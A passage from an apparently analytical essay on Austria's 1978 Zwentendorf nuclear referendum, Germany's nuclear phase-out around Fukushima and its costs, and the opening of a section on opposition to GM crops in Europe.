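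The law both introduced a requirement for permission and granted that permission, so if voters rejected it, the plant's legal position would be what it had been before. The vote bound parliament on the law, but the plant had never needed that law. This may be why The Press' *Kreisky may quit over atom poll* (1978), a report in a New Zealand newspaper, called the referendum constitutionally non-binding, while Martinovsky calls it binding.

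### A majority of 30,068

On 5 November 1978, 1,606,777 Austrians voted against the plant and 1,576,709 voted for it, or 50.47 percent to 49.53 percent. Turnout was 64.1 percent, low for Austria. The margin of 30,068 votes was less than half the number of spoilt or blank ballots.

| State | Turnout (%) | Against (%) | Lead of No over Yes (votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorarlberg | 75.8 | 84.4 | 87,317 |
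| Tyrol | 44.5 | 65.8 | 49,446 |
| Salzburg | 61.0 | 56.8 | 22,371 |
| Upper Austria | 68.0 | 52.7 | 29,291 |
| Lower Austria | 71.8 | 49.1 | −11,508 |
| Styria | 58.0 | 47.2 | −25,279 |
| Carinthia | 63.0 | 45.9 | −17,771 |
| Vienna | 63.7 | 44.6 | −79,429 |
| Burgenland | 68.0 | 40.2 | −24,370 |

The west voted against the plant, and the east and south voted for it. Industrial areas favoured it and farming areas did not. Opposition was also stronger near nuclear sites, including foreign ones. In Tulln, a town neighbouring Zwentendorf, 63 percent voted against the plant. Zwentendorf itself voted 55.6 percent in favour, perhaps because the project had brought the municipality money.

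Vorarlberg had the highest turnout and the most lopsided result. The other eight states together favored the plant by 57,249 votes, and Vorarlberg overturned that majority. Even if Vorarlberg had voted in the same proportions as Tyrol, the next most opposed state, the plant would have won nationally by about 17,000 votes.

People in Vorarlberg had been arguing about nuclear power since the Rüthi protests, and the state's leading newspaper had opposed the technology throughout the decade. Party loyalty did little to help the plant. The SPÖ had won 35.6 percent of the state's vote in the 1975 election, but only 15.6 percent voted for Zwentendorf, and the party's state branch had come out against the plant in 1977. The state government gave opponents 500,000 schillings for their campaign. Tollmann added that people in Vorarlberg had learned from their Swiss neighbours to vote on a referendum's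 subject rather than on the government.

### Were voters punishing Kreisky?

On 23 October, two weeks before the vote, Kreisky told journalists that he would not say he was certain to stay in office if he lost. Many Austrians still believe this remark decided the result because ÖVP supporters who had nothing against the plant voted No to get rid of the chancellor. Bayer traces this belief partly to speeches like those ÖVP politicians gave in parliament two days after the vote, complaining that Kreisky had turned a factual question into a party matter.

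The vote followed party lines. *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) describes the campaign as indirectly a contest between government and opposition, with the unions and employers on the government's side. In a study published in July 1979, 52 percent of SPÖ supporters said they had voted Yes and 13 percent No, compared with 9 percent Yes and 53 percent No among ÖVP supporters. In Vienna, the wealthy Inner City voted 72 percent against the plant, while the working-class district of Simmering voted 68 percent for it.

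But an ÖVP supporter could have voted No because the party had spent months calling the plant unsafe, which is also a party effect but does not depend on anything Kreisky said in October. Support had also begun to weaken before his remark. Kreisky wrote in his memoirs that he campaigned so forcefully because the polls were alarming and his own voters were not planning to turn out, and that the defeat would have been much heavier if he had not intervened. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Bayer also places the remark after the decline in the polls.

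The SPÖ won the election of May 1979 with 51 percent of the vote, the best result in its history. This shows that Kreisky's own supporters had not turned against him, but it is weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that people voted No to bring him down. The people said to have done so were ÖVP supporters, who would not have voted for him in any case.

Heinz Stockinger, in PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, argues that the chancellor's remark helped the plant. He relies on a survey from the summer of 1980, in which a Salzburg institute asked 1,500 people how they would vote if Austria held the referendum again. Overall, 52.5 percent were against the plant, but among those certain to vote, 51.4 percent were for it. Opponents made up 64 percent of those who might or certainly would stay at home. The institute explained that most of these opponents were SPÖ supporters who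 would rather not vote than defy their party. If the same was true in 1978, loyalty to Kreisky kept some opponents from voting.

Stockinger is a partisan witness. He sat on the IÖAG's coordinating committee in 1978 and wrote the article in 2006 for an anti-nuclear group in Salzburg, so he had reason to want to show that the public had rejected nuclear power on its merits. He replies, in effect, that the plant's supporters had an interest too, because they could justify a second vote if party politics had distorted the first.

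The survey's sample of 1,500 gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so neither 52.5 nor 51.4 percent reliably shows which side was ahead. The difference between likely voters and the rest is much too large to be chance. But the question was about a hypothetical vote in 1980, when Kreisky's job was not at stake, so the answers measure general loyalty to the SPÖ and cannot isolate the effect of his remark.

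Bayer believes a different group of absent voters decided the result, namely ÖVP supporters of nuclear power who stayed at home because their party gave them no reason to vote. The ÖVP had told its followers to decide by their conscience, and only Taus had clearly declared for No. Bayer cites a 1979 analysis which found that many people had not voted in municipalities and districts where the ÖVP was dominant.

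Such figures show where turnout was low, but not which residents stayed home or how they would have voted. Tyrol and Vorarlberg were both conservative states, yet Tyrol had the lowest turnout in Austria and Vorarlberg the highest. The July 1979 study also offers little support for Bayer's claim, since 23 percent of ÖVP supporters and 22 percent of SPÖ supporters said they had not voted. People do hide abstention, and only 24 percent of all respondents admitted to it when the true figure was 36 percent. Bayer could still be right if most of those who hid it were ÖVP supporters, but nobody has shown that they were.

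The study concluded that the party effects roughly cancelled out. Some SPÖ supporters who disliked the plant stayed at home, some ÖVP supporters who liked it voted No, and without these two effects the result would have been much the same. Karl Blecha, a senior SPÖ official who favoured nuclear power, chaired the organisation behind the study. The finding cleared his chancellor of blame, but it is somewhat more credible because it also undermined the case for trying again.

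The winning margin was 0.6 percent of the electorate, so almost any influence could have changed the outcome, and several of these accounts could be true at once. The evidence is stronger for a general party effect than for a revolt against Kreisky.

### The ban and the idle plant

On the night of the vote, Kreisky told Fischer that a very narrow No was better than an equally narrow Yes, because a narrow Yes would have plagued the party until the election. He offered to resign, but the SPÖ's leaders refused and gave him wider powers.

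The No vote did not legally block the plant, so Kreisky and his advisers feared that its owners might go to court to get their operating permit. The government's lawyers drafted a short law against building or starting up nuclear power plants, and parliament passed it unanimously in December 1978. Bayer infers from the unanimity that no party expected to gain from the issue in the coming election. Both big parties said that only another referendum could reverse the ban.

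The owners considered converting the plant to run on fossil fuel. Austria's international commitments ruled out oil, converting to coal would have cost about as much as a new power station, and nobody could guarantee enough gas. So they kept the reactor in working order and waited.

In November 1980 supporters and opponents of the plant each ran a national petition. The unions helped to collect 421,282 signatures for repealing the ban, and 147,016 people signed the rival petition, which asked parliament to convert the plant and put the ban into the constitution. The supporters were better organised and collected almost three times as many signatures, although a small majority had still opposed the plant in that summer's survey. Parliament had to consider the repeal petition because it had passed 200,000 signatures, but a committee met 13 times without reaching a conclusion.

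Bayer writes, without giving figures, that polls in the first half of the 1980s showed a clear shift in favour of nuclear power. By 1984 Fred Sinowatz, Kreisky's successor, was seeking a second referendum. The SPÖ had said it would call one only with a two-thirds majority in parliament, which required ÖVP votes. The SPÖ offered to free deputies from party discipline so that nobody would have to admit a change of position. One of the ÖVP's economic spokesmen sounded willing, but the talks failed. On 21 March 1985 the proposal won by 91 votes to 90, far short of two thirds. The ÖVP voted against it as a bloc, as did most of the FPÖ, even though the FPÖ was then governing with the SPÖ.

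The owners soon decided to wind up the company. The plant cost 14 billion schillings (about 1.02 billion euros), including maintenance and closure. The owners had sued the state for 7.2 billion schillings in compensation but eventually lost.

Thirteen months after the vote in parliament, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Within days of learning how bad the accident was, Sinowatz and both big parties' candidates for president declared the project permanently over. Another petition, for a "nuclear-free Austria", drew 248,787 signatures in 1997, and in 1999 parliament wrote the ban into the constitution, where only a two-thirds majority can remove it. The plant's present owner, a regional energy company, generates solar power on the site and shows visitors round the reactor.

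### Who made Austria anti-nuclear

Bayer, who read the parliamentary debates from 1978 to 1986, argues that Austria's consensus against nuclear power dates from Chernobyl. Austrians commonly say that a popular movement defeated the plant and that the country has rejected nuclear power ever since, but he found that this story leaves out the years between the referendum and Chernobyl. He argues that the movement put nuclear power on the agenda at the right moment, but that the parties took over the issue after the referendum and the movement largely disappeared. He found no sign that it influenced the debate of 1985. That March, an SPÖ deputy told parliament that more than 350 reactors around the world were operating without a catastrophe. After Chernobyl, in his account, politicians who had been trying to open the plant began to present Austria as a nation that had always known better.

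Bayer argues persuasively that Austria had no firm consensus against nuclear power in 1978, since the governing party tried to start the same plant seven years later. But his evidence shows less about why the plant never ran.

From 1979 to 1983 the SPÖ governed alone with an absolute majority and still wanted nuclear power. The ban was an ordinary law, which the party's majority could have repealed. It did not, because the voters had decided and both parties had promised to hold another referendum before any repeal. That promise could constrain the government without the movement remaining active. Bayer points out that the parties had to expect opponents to mobilise again if they called a second vote.

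His explanation of the result in Vorarlberg also fits poorly with his emphasis on party leaders. Without the state's exceptionally high No vote, Austrians would have approved the plant. He attributes that vote to the Rüthi protests and the local newspaper, both of which were influencing opinion years before Taus and Kreisky fell out.

The referendum probably also shaped how Austria responded to Chernobyl. By 1986 the country had no operating reactor, and the owners had already given up on Zwentendorf, so politicians could renounce nuclear power with almost no further loss. If the plant had opened in 1979, renouncing nuclear power would have meant shutting down a working power station and replacing its electricity.

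Some of the campaigners later founded green parties, including one that Tollmann led. A green alliance won 13 percent of the vote in Vorarlberg's state election in 1984, and the Greens entered the national parliament in 1986.

Zwentendorf would almost certainly have opened without organised opposition, because no official body with the power to stop it wanted to. But the opposition could not have won without the ÖVP withdrawing its support and Kreisky calling a vote. Kreisky called the vote, which the law did not require, because he wrongly believed he would win it.

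## Germany's nuclear exit before and after Fukushima

When the accident at Fukushima began in March 2011, Germany had 17 reactors, which produced just under a quarter of its electricity. Closing them was a reversal, which governments usually find harder than a halt like Austria's. Opponents had been fighting the plants since the early 1970s, and a law to close every reactor had been in force since 2002. The decision looks sudden because Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives less than five months before the accident and ordered the oldest ones off four days after it.

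### Wyhl, the Greens and Chernobyl

A protest at Wyhl, a village near the vineyards of the upper Rhine, made nuclear power a national issue in West Germany. Workers began clearing the site for a nuclear plant on 17 February 1975, and local people occupied it the next day. The police removed them two days later, and television viewers saw officers dragging farmers and their wives through the mud. On 23 February about 30,000 people came back, and the state government stopped trying to remove them. A court withdrew the building licence in March. A higher court allowed construction again in 1982, but demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected, and the state's premier shelved the project.

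In *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy*, the political scientist Miranda Schreurs (2014) describes a campaign of about ten years. The protesters also collected petitions, built alliances abroad and ran candidates for election. Similar campaigns elsewhere had mixed results. Some 100,000 people marched against the reactor at Brokdorf in 1981, but it opened in 1986. In 1988, after violent clashes, the industry gave up a plant at Wackersdorf for reprocessing used fuel, but its poor economics may have mattered as much as the protests.

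The campaigns' most lasting result was the Green party, which activists helped to found in 1980. In 1983 it won 5.6 percent of the vote and entered the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. Germany gives seats in proportion to votes to any party that wins at least 5 percent. In Britain or the United States, the same share of the vote would probably have won no seats. From then on, the Greens could take votes from the established parties over nuclear power at every election, and the Social Democrats (SPD) had the most to lose.

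Fallout from Chernobyl reached Germany in the spring of 1986. Officials told people not to drink milk, eat leafy vegetables or let their children play outside. The SPD, which had been divided over nuclear power, supported a phase-out after the accident. The conservative CDU, its Bavarian sister party the CSU, and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) still supported the technology. They argued that German reactors had a safer design than Soviet ones and that German regulators were stricter. That argument was reasonable after Chernobyl but would be much harder to make after Fukushima.

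Schreurs calls Chernobyl the beginning of the end for the German nuclear industry, because the authorities approved no new plants afterwards. The timing only partly supports this, since the utilities had begun their last three reactors in 1982, four years before the accident. Chernobyl had a clearer effect on the political parties. One of the two parties able to lead a government now wanted the reactors closed, and the two remained divided over this until 2011.

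### The first phase-out law

The SPD and the Greens formed a government after the 1998 election and opened talks with the electricity companies. The government could have tried to close the reactors without the companies' consent, but the companies would probably have sued for compensation. The two sides reached a deal in June 2000, and the law based on it took effect in 2002. It banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce. The negotiators calculated these limits from an average working life of 32 years.

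A reactor that normally produced 10 terawatt-hours a year and had an allowance of 100 would have to close after ten years, or after twelve if it stood idle for two years of repairs. Companies could also transfer allowances between reactors. The law therefore set no closing dates, though the last reactors were expected to stop in the early 2020s. A company with an old reactor could run it sparingly and hope that a government friendlier to nuclear power took office before the allowance ran out.

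According to Schreurs, the industry did what it could to slow the exit. Only two power reactors, at Stade and Obrigheim, closed under the law before Fukushima. But the deal made an exit the legal default, so any later government that wanted to keep the reactors running longer had to pass a law and defend it in public.

### The extension of 2010

A government friendlier to nuclear power took office in 2009, when the conservatives and the FDP won a majority. In the autumn of 2010 it gave the seven oldest reactors 8 more years each and the other ten 14 more years, which moved the last closure to the mid-2030s. Ministers called nuclear power a bridge to renewable energy and introduced a tax on nuclear fuel to help fund the transition. They kept the ban on new reactors, so their plan only slowed the exit.

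The Bundestag passed the extension on 28 October 2010 by 308 votes to 289. The government had lost its majority in the Bundesrat, the upper house that represents the states, so it designed the law to avoid a vote there. States led by the SPD prepared to challenge the law in court. Protesters had mobilized before the vote. About 120,000 people formed a human chain between two northern reactors in April, and tens of thousands surrounded Merkel's office in September.

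The extension was politically weak when the accident happened because it was a few months old, it had passed with a narrow majority, and the opposition intended to repeal it.

### March 2011

On 11 March an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, and the fuel in three reactors melted over the following days. This was a trigger event, a sudden event that moves opinion or gives politicians a reason to act. German campaigners had already planned to demonstrate against the extension on 12 March, which turned out to be the day of the first explosion at the plant. About 60,000 people formed a 45-kilometre chain from Stuttgart to the reactors at Neckarwestheim.

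On 14 March Merkel suspended the extension for three months. That evening about 110,000 people protested in some 450 towns. On 15 March the federal government and the states with reactors agreed to shut the seven oldest during this moratorium. Krümmel, a newer reactor that was already idle after technical faults, also stayed off. Eight of Germany's 17 reactors were therefore out of service before anyone had examined whether the accident in Japan revealed a fault in them. This haste led to a 2013 ruling by an administrative court in Hesse that the state had acted unlawfully when it ordered the two reactors at Biblis to stop.

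In polls taken in the days after the accident, about 80 percent of Germans opposed the extension. In surveys by the polling company GlobeScan, the share of Germans opposed to building new reactors rose from 73 percent in 2005 to 90 percent later in 2011. In France, the share rose from 66 to 83 percent in the same surveys, but the country kept its nuclear programme.

Six years before the accident, 73 percent of Germans were already opposed, so the accident did not create the majority. It probably made the issue more important to voters, and the election in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March gives some evidence of this. The CDU had governed this rich southwestern state since 1953. The day before the vote, about 250,000 people demonstrated in four German cities. Turnout rose to 66 percent, from 53 percent at the previous election. The Greens' share of the vote rose from 11.7 to 24.2 percent, while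 the CDU's fell from 44.2 to 39.0 and the FDP's from 10.7 to 5.3.

The Greens and the SPD together won 71 of the 138 seats, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state. Voters had also been quarrelling for months over an expensive new railway station in Stuttgart. But the CDU's premier, Stefan Mappus, had loudly supported extending reactor lifetimes, and in December 2010 he had arranged for the state to buy a large share of EnBW, the company that ran its reactors. The new coalition's majority was only four seats, so the Fukushima accident could easily have decided the result.

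### What the Ethics Commission argued

Merkel asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, made up of technical experts, reported in May that German plants had better protection against floods and power failures than Fukushima. It did not call for any of them to close immediately. She asked the Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply the broader question of whether Germany should use nuclear power at all.

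The ethics commission had 17 members, including a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, a trade union leader and the head of the chemical company BASF. Klaus Töpfer, a former CDU environment minister, co-chaired it. Merkel invited neither the nuclear industry nor the environmental groups. Schreurs, a member, thinks Merkel left them out deliberately, perhaps to keep the discussion from becoming ideological.

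The commission worked from 4 April to 28 May. Its report, the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply's *Germany’s energy transition* (2011), began by conceding that Fukushima had changed how people saw the risks of nuclear power but not the risks themselves. The commission gave three reasons for the change. The accident had happened in a country as technically advanced as Germany. Weeks later, nobody could say how far the damage would extend. The wave that caused the accident was larger than the plant's designers had allowed for, which cast doubt on every safety calculation based on a list of expected dangers.

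The members disagreed about how to judge such a risk. Engineers usually multiply the damage an accident would do by its probability. By this method, an energy source that kills 10 people every year through pollution is as dangerous as one that kills nobody except in an accident once in 10,000 years that kills 100,000, because both cause an average of 10 deaths a year.

Some members rejected the method for nuclear power. They argued that the worst accident has no clear limit in space or time, so nobody can estimate the damage to multiply by its probability. Society learns to make roads and buildings safer by studying failures, but they thought reactor accidents were too serious to learn from in this way. They concluded that Germany should rule out such an accident, whatever the advantages of nuclear power. The report calls this the categorical position.

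Other members held that every source of energy has risks and that the only sensible course is to compare them. The answer could therefore differ between countries and change over time, and nuclear power might be acceptable where the alternatives are worse. They concluded that Germany in 2011 should replace its reactors with wind, solar power and more efficient use of energy, because it was able to and nearly all studies rated these alternatives as less harmful.

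Both groups could agree to recommend closing the reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them. Supporters of nuclear power could do so without giving up their general beliefs about the technology. The commission thought the closures could be completed within ten years. It considered the eight idle reactors already unnecessary because the country was managing without their 8.5 gigawatts.

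The comparative argument works only if the replacement is less risky. The commission recognised this and warned that Germany could not simply buy nuclear electricity from its neighbours or burn more fossil fuel. It also proposed an annual review to help decide which reactors could close and when. The government instead wrote fixed dates into the law, so the closures no longer depended on what was replacing the reactors.

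By the commission's first meeting, eight reactors were offline and Merkel had shown which way she was leaning. The commission noted in its report that in many parts of society the debate had already moved from whether to leave nuclear power to when. The report is therefore better evidence of how the government justified the exit than of what caused it.

### The vote of 30 June

The governing parties agreed on a nuclear exit on 30 May 2011. A month later the Bundestag approved it by 513 votes to 79, with 8 abstentions. The Bundestag's *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011) lists how every member voted. *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*, published by the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), records that the conservatives, the FDP, the SPD and the Greens supported the law and that most of the No votes came from the Left party. The Left wanted a faster exit,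 so very few members voted to keep nuclear power.

The law took effect on 6 August. It closed the eight idle reactors for good and set shutdown deadlines for the other nine: one each in 2015, 2017 and 2019, three in 2021 and three in 2022.

How much the vote changed depends on which earlier law it is compared with. Under the 2010 extension, the last reactors would have run until the mid-2030s, so the new law brought the end forward by more than ten years. Under the 2002 law, they would have stopped in the early 2020s anyway. Compared with that law, the main changes were the immediate loss of eight reactors and the fixed closing dates, which companies could not delay by running a reactor less. A future parliament could still reverse the decision, as this one had just reversed the 2010 extension. By September, Wettmann (2011) was discussing in *Germany's withdrawal from nuclear energy* whether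 Germany might revise the decision.

### Why Merkel changed course

In a poll taken shortly after the moratorium, 71 percent of respondents called it a tactical move before the state elections. According to minutes leaked shortly before the vote in Baden-Württemberg, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, told industrialists on 14 March that the elections were putting pressure on politicians and that their decisions were therefore not always rational. The industry federation said that the minutes had misreported the remark.

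National electoral concerns explain the exit better than fear of losing one state alone, because the government made the closures permanent after the CDU had already lost that state. In early April one national poll put the Greens at 28 percent, ahead of the SPD, and a federal election was due in 2013. The CDU also had little hope of governing with the Greens while it defended nuclear power, and the exit removed that obstacle.

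Merkel gave a different account in June 2011, when she told parliament that she had accepted the small remaining risk of nuclear power because she did not believe a serious accident would happen in a highly developed country, and that Fukushima had shown her otherwise. She had trained as a physicist and served as environment minister, so she already knew the theoretical risk, but the accident could have weakened her trust that careful engineers would prevent such a disaster. The moratorium came too early to be based on a new study of German reactors, and the technical experts later gave her no new reason to fear them. But she still defended the exit in her 2024 memoirs, when she had no votes to win and public opinion had turned against it.

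Merkel's motives matter less than they seem to, because in most countries a leader who feared voters or had lost confidence in reactors would normally have ordered inspections, promised stricter rules and waited. Merkel could do more because her opponents had prepared the alternative. The utilities had once signed a phase-out schedule, and renewable sources already supplied about 17 percent of electricity, helped by a law that the SPD and the Greens had passed in 2000. Two large opposition parties were also certain to vote for an exit, so she did not need to persuade all of her own side.

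The extension might well have survived without the accident. Schreurs thinks so too, and the conservatives won the 2013 election easily, although by then they needed the SPD as a coalition partner. The movement's counterfactual influence on the exit was also large, because there would have been no Green Party to fear and no phase-out law to restore without it. Most of that influence came through institutions the movement had built over more than 30 years. The marches of March 2011 added pressure, but Merkel had begun to take the decision before the largest of them.

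### Compensation for the owners

The closures cost the electricity companies income they had counted on. E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall challenged the 2011 law in the Constitutional Court, and their claims were expected to reach about €19 billion, according to press reports.

In December 2016 the court largely upheld the exit. Parliament could shorten the reactors' lives without paying for everything the companies might have earned, partly because the extra years granted in 2010 were a political decision that the companies had done nothing to earn. But the judges required compensation for investments that some companies had made in their plants after the extension, trusting that it would last. They also required it for allowances from the 2000 deal that some companies could not use up before the fixed closing dates.

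After more litigation, the government agreed in March 2021 to pay €2.43 billion in total, of which Vattenfall received €1.43 billion. Much of the bill can be traced to how politicians managed the exit. Parliament passed an extension, companies invested because of it, and parliament then cancelled it within a year of passing it.

### Coal, air pollution and the cost of closing early

The cost to the public was probably much larger. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated it at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Even the lower figure for a single year is more than the government paid the companies in total.

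The three economists used hourly records of German power plants' output and machine learning to find out how each plant's output varied with demand and other conditions. They then predicted what the plants would have produced if the closed reactors had still been running. The difference between the predicted and recorded output is the effect of the exit. They estimated the air pollution from the extra output and the deaths from that pollution, then expressed the deaths in money using a standard value for reducing the risk of death.

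Coal plants and imported electricity made up most of the shortfall. Fine particles and other pollutants from burning fossil fuel account for more than half of the estimated cost, because they increase deaths from heart and lung disease. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year, according to Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*. This figure is statistical, so the people who died can't be identified, and most would have been exposed to some pollution anyway.

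Between 2011 and 2017, new wind and solar plants produced more than enough electricity to match what the reactors had supplied, as defenders of the exit often point out. But if the reactors had kept running, those plants could have replaced coal instead. By the study's estimate, Germany would have burned a third less coal and a quarter less gas for electricity.

This comparison assumes that Germany would have built as many wind turbines and solar panels without the exit. The assumption seems fair for the 2011 decision alone, since the subsidies were already in place. It is more doubtful for the anti-nuclear movement as a whole, because the movement and the Greens had done much to get those subsidies passed. If decades of protest brought forward both the end of nuclear power and the growth of renewables, the study includes only the effects of the first.

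Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, raised a different objection. Delucchi told Grist that everyone already knew coal probably does more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question is how much nuclear power the world should have once it has given up fossil fuels. Stephen Jarvis, one of the economists, agreed that specialists knew about the harm from coal, but replied that the German debate had been about electricity prices and carbon emissions and had paid little attention to air pollution. Delucchi's question about what a government should plan for in 2050 doesn't undermine the study's estimate, which concerns the air Germans were breathing in 2015.

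The more serious dispute is about the accidents that the exit prevented. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the probability or cost of an accident to think the exit was worth it. A rough calculation shows why. Schreurs cites an estimate of one Chernobyl-scale accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the world's 430 or so reactors would have one about every 23 years, which is close to the actual interval between Chernobyl and Fukushima. The ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017 would together have a one in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year. To justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, an accident would have to do €3 trillion to €8 trillion of damage.

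In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then less than €200 billion. A German accident could cost more, because Germany is densely populated and the wind carried much of Fukushima's fallout out to sea. It would still have to be at least 15 times as expensive as Fukushima.

Members of the Ethics Commission who took the categorical position would reject this calculation, because they thought no one could put a limit on the damage from an accident. The commission's comparative argument is more open to criticism. The commission recommended closing reactors only when something less risky could replace them, and it warned against relying on fossil fuel and imported nuclear power. Germany then relied on coal and imports for much of the following decade.

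WePlanet (2026), an environmental group that supports nuclear power, gives a higher estimate of 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026, compared with about 16,500 at a rate of 1,100 a year. Part of the gap probably comes from WePlanet's assumption that fossil fuel, almost all of it coal, replaced nearly all the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced a substantial share.

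### The last three reactors

In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and over the following months Germany lost most of its Russian gas. The law required the last three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, to close on 31 December. The FDP, by then in government with the SPD and the Greens, wanted to keep them running longer. Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister, was willing to hold two of them in reserve for the winter. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended the argument by ordering that all three run until 15 April 2023. They ran on the fuel they already had until that date, then closed.

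Opinion had changed by then. In August 2022 the monthly survey for the broadcaster ARD found that only 15 percent of Germans wanted the reactors to close at the end of the year as planned, while 41 percent wanted to keep them running for a few more months and another 41 percent wanted to use nuclear power in the long term. In April 2023, 59 percent called the exit wrong and 34 percent called it right. Two years later, a survey for the price comparison company Verivox found that 55 percent wanted to return to nuclear power and 36 percent were against it. The questions differ from those of 2011, so the numbers do not measure the change exactly, but they show that the majority had moved from supporting the exit to opposing it.

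This majority has so far had much less effect than the earlier one. Friedrich Merz of the CDU, chancellor since May 2025, has called the exit a serious strategic mistake but treats it as irreversible. Before the election, the CDU promised to examine a restart, but it governs with the SPD, which firmly opposes one. Their coalition agreement supports nuclear fusion research but does not revive the old reactors. The division among elites that helped opponents of nuclear power for 25 years before the accident now helps preserve the exit.

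Pressure to return to nuclear power continued through 2026. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) proposed a restart in March, as Taiwan's Central News Agency reported in June, while veterans of the anti-nuclear movement insisted that there could be no going back. In the same month, a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers wrote to the government that reactivation was technically feasible and sensible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). In November, more experts called for a new energy policy that includes nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie als Lösung* (2026). Germany's neighbours have moved faster toward nuclear power. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026), published on 4 December, presents Germany as the main open question.

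### Why dismantling makes a return hard

German law requires the owners to dismantle a closed reactor without delay. They first remove the used fuel and flush the cooling circuit with chemicals to remove radioactive deposits. Workers then cut up the pipes, pumps and other large parts inside the containment building, starting with those no longer needed for safety. At some sites, demolition crews have already blown up the cooling towers. A reactor that has only been shut down may need little more than fuel, inspections and staff to restart. After a few years of dismantling, its owner would have to replace large components, and German industry has stopped making many of them.

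The control room staff have also retired or found other jobs, and new operators need years of plant-specific training. The last three reactors skipped the full safety review due in 2019 because they were about to close, so a regulator would want one before any restart. Parliament would also have to change the law, since the 2011 act ended the right to operate the plants and a 2002 ban prevents building new ones.

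Supporters of a return to nuclear power think these obstacles are manageable. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the German site News.de, discusses a study claiming a return is possible within four years. The commentary accepts that much is technically possible but argues that the costs would outweigh the benefits.

A restart would also need a company willing to do it. In 2022, while the last plants were intact, the operators told the government they were open to talks about running them longer. By early 2025, E.ON, RWE and EnBW had all ruled out a return, and EnBW described the state of its reactors as practically irreversible. A company that stopped dismantling would have to spend heavily on a plant that the next government might close again, and German governments had changed the closing dates three times since 2002.

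The German owners began dismantling their reactors, whereas the owners of Zwentendorf in Austria kept theirs in working order for years after the vote, so politicians could try to open it when opinion shifted.

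## Genetically modified crops in Europe

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops kept them out of nearly every field in Europe, even though seeds are harder for a government to control than a reactor it can find and order to close. Seeds are cheap, multiply by themselves and will grow on any suitable farm. The opponents succeeded because European law required a permit to sell GM seeds, and in 1998 the authorities stopped issuing permits. Supermarkets had started to remove GM ingredients before most governments acted. The opposition contained the technology but did not stop it, because farmers in the Americas kept planting GM crops and European livestock kept eating them.

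### What a GM crop is

Conventional breeders cross two plants and keep the offspring they like. Genetic engineers insert a chosen piece of DNA, often from a different species, into a plant's cells and grow whole plants from the altered cells. Most GM crops are engineered for herbicide tolerance, insect resistance or both. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller that kills the plants around them, so a farmer can spray the whole field. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that lets them make a protein poisonous to certain caterpillars. The American company Monsanto sold both kinds. Its herbicide-tolerant soybean reached the market in 1996, and its Bt maize, MON810, is the only GM crop that European farmers grow today.

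Both traits save farmers work or reduce their losses, but they don't make food taste better or keep longer, and any effect on prices was too small for shoppers to notice.

### How a few governments could block a crop

Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to sell a genetically modified crop applied to the authorities of one member state. If they were satisfied, the other governments could comment, and if any of them objected, a committee of national officials voted. If the committee did not approve the crop, ministers voted on it in the Council. Approval at either stage needed a qualified majority, in which large countries had more votes. In 1999 the 15 members had 87 votes and approval took 62, so governments with 26 votes could block a crop. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which led the opposition that year, had 30 votes together.

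If ministers did not decide within three months, the directive required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to approve the product itself. In January 1997 the Commission approved a Bt maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy this way, although only France had voted for it. Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned the maize under a clause that let a country restrict an approved product it had reason to think dangerous. The European Parliament condemned the Commission almost unanimously.

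The five governments could therefore block new crops only while the Commission was unwilling to overrule them. It was in a poor position to do so after March 1999, when all the commissioners resigned over a fraud scandal and stayed on as caretakers.

### The scares of 1996 to 1999

In March 1996 the British government told Parliament that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably infected people. Ministers had insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 one of them had offered a hamburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of television cameras. Although BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, the same kind of officials and scientific committees were now asking the public to trust their assurances that GM food was safe.

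The first GM soybeans arrived from the United States that autumn. They made up only about 2 percent of the American harvest, but exporters mixed them with the rest. European retailers asked for separate shipments and did not get them. Manufacturers put soy oil, flour or lecithin into more than half of all processed foods, so shoppers had no practical way to avoid GM soy.

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The news put genetic technology on front pages across Europe, though Dolly had no connection with crops.

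The last of the scares did concern GM food. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats had stunted growth and weakened immune systems after eating potatoes with an added gene for an insect-killing protein. No company was selling these potatoes. The institute suspended Pusztai within days. In February 1999 a group of scientists publicly defended him, and newspapers ran stories about GM food for weeks. In June the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded that his experiments were too flawed to support the claim.

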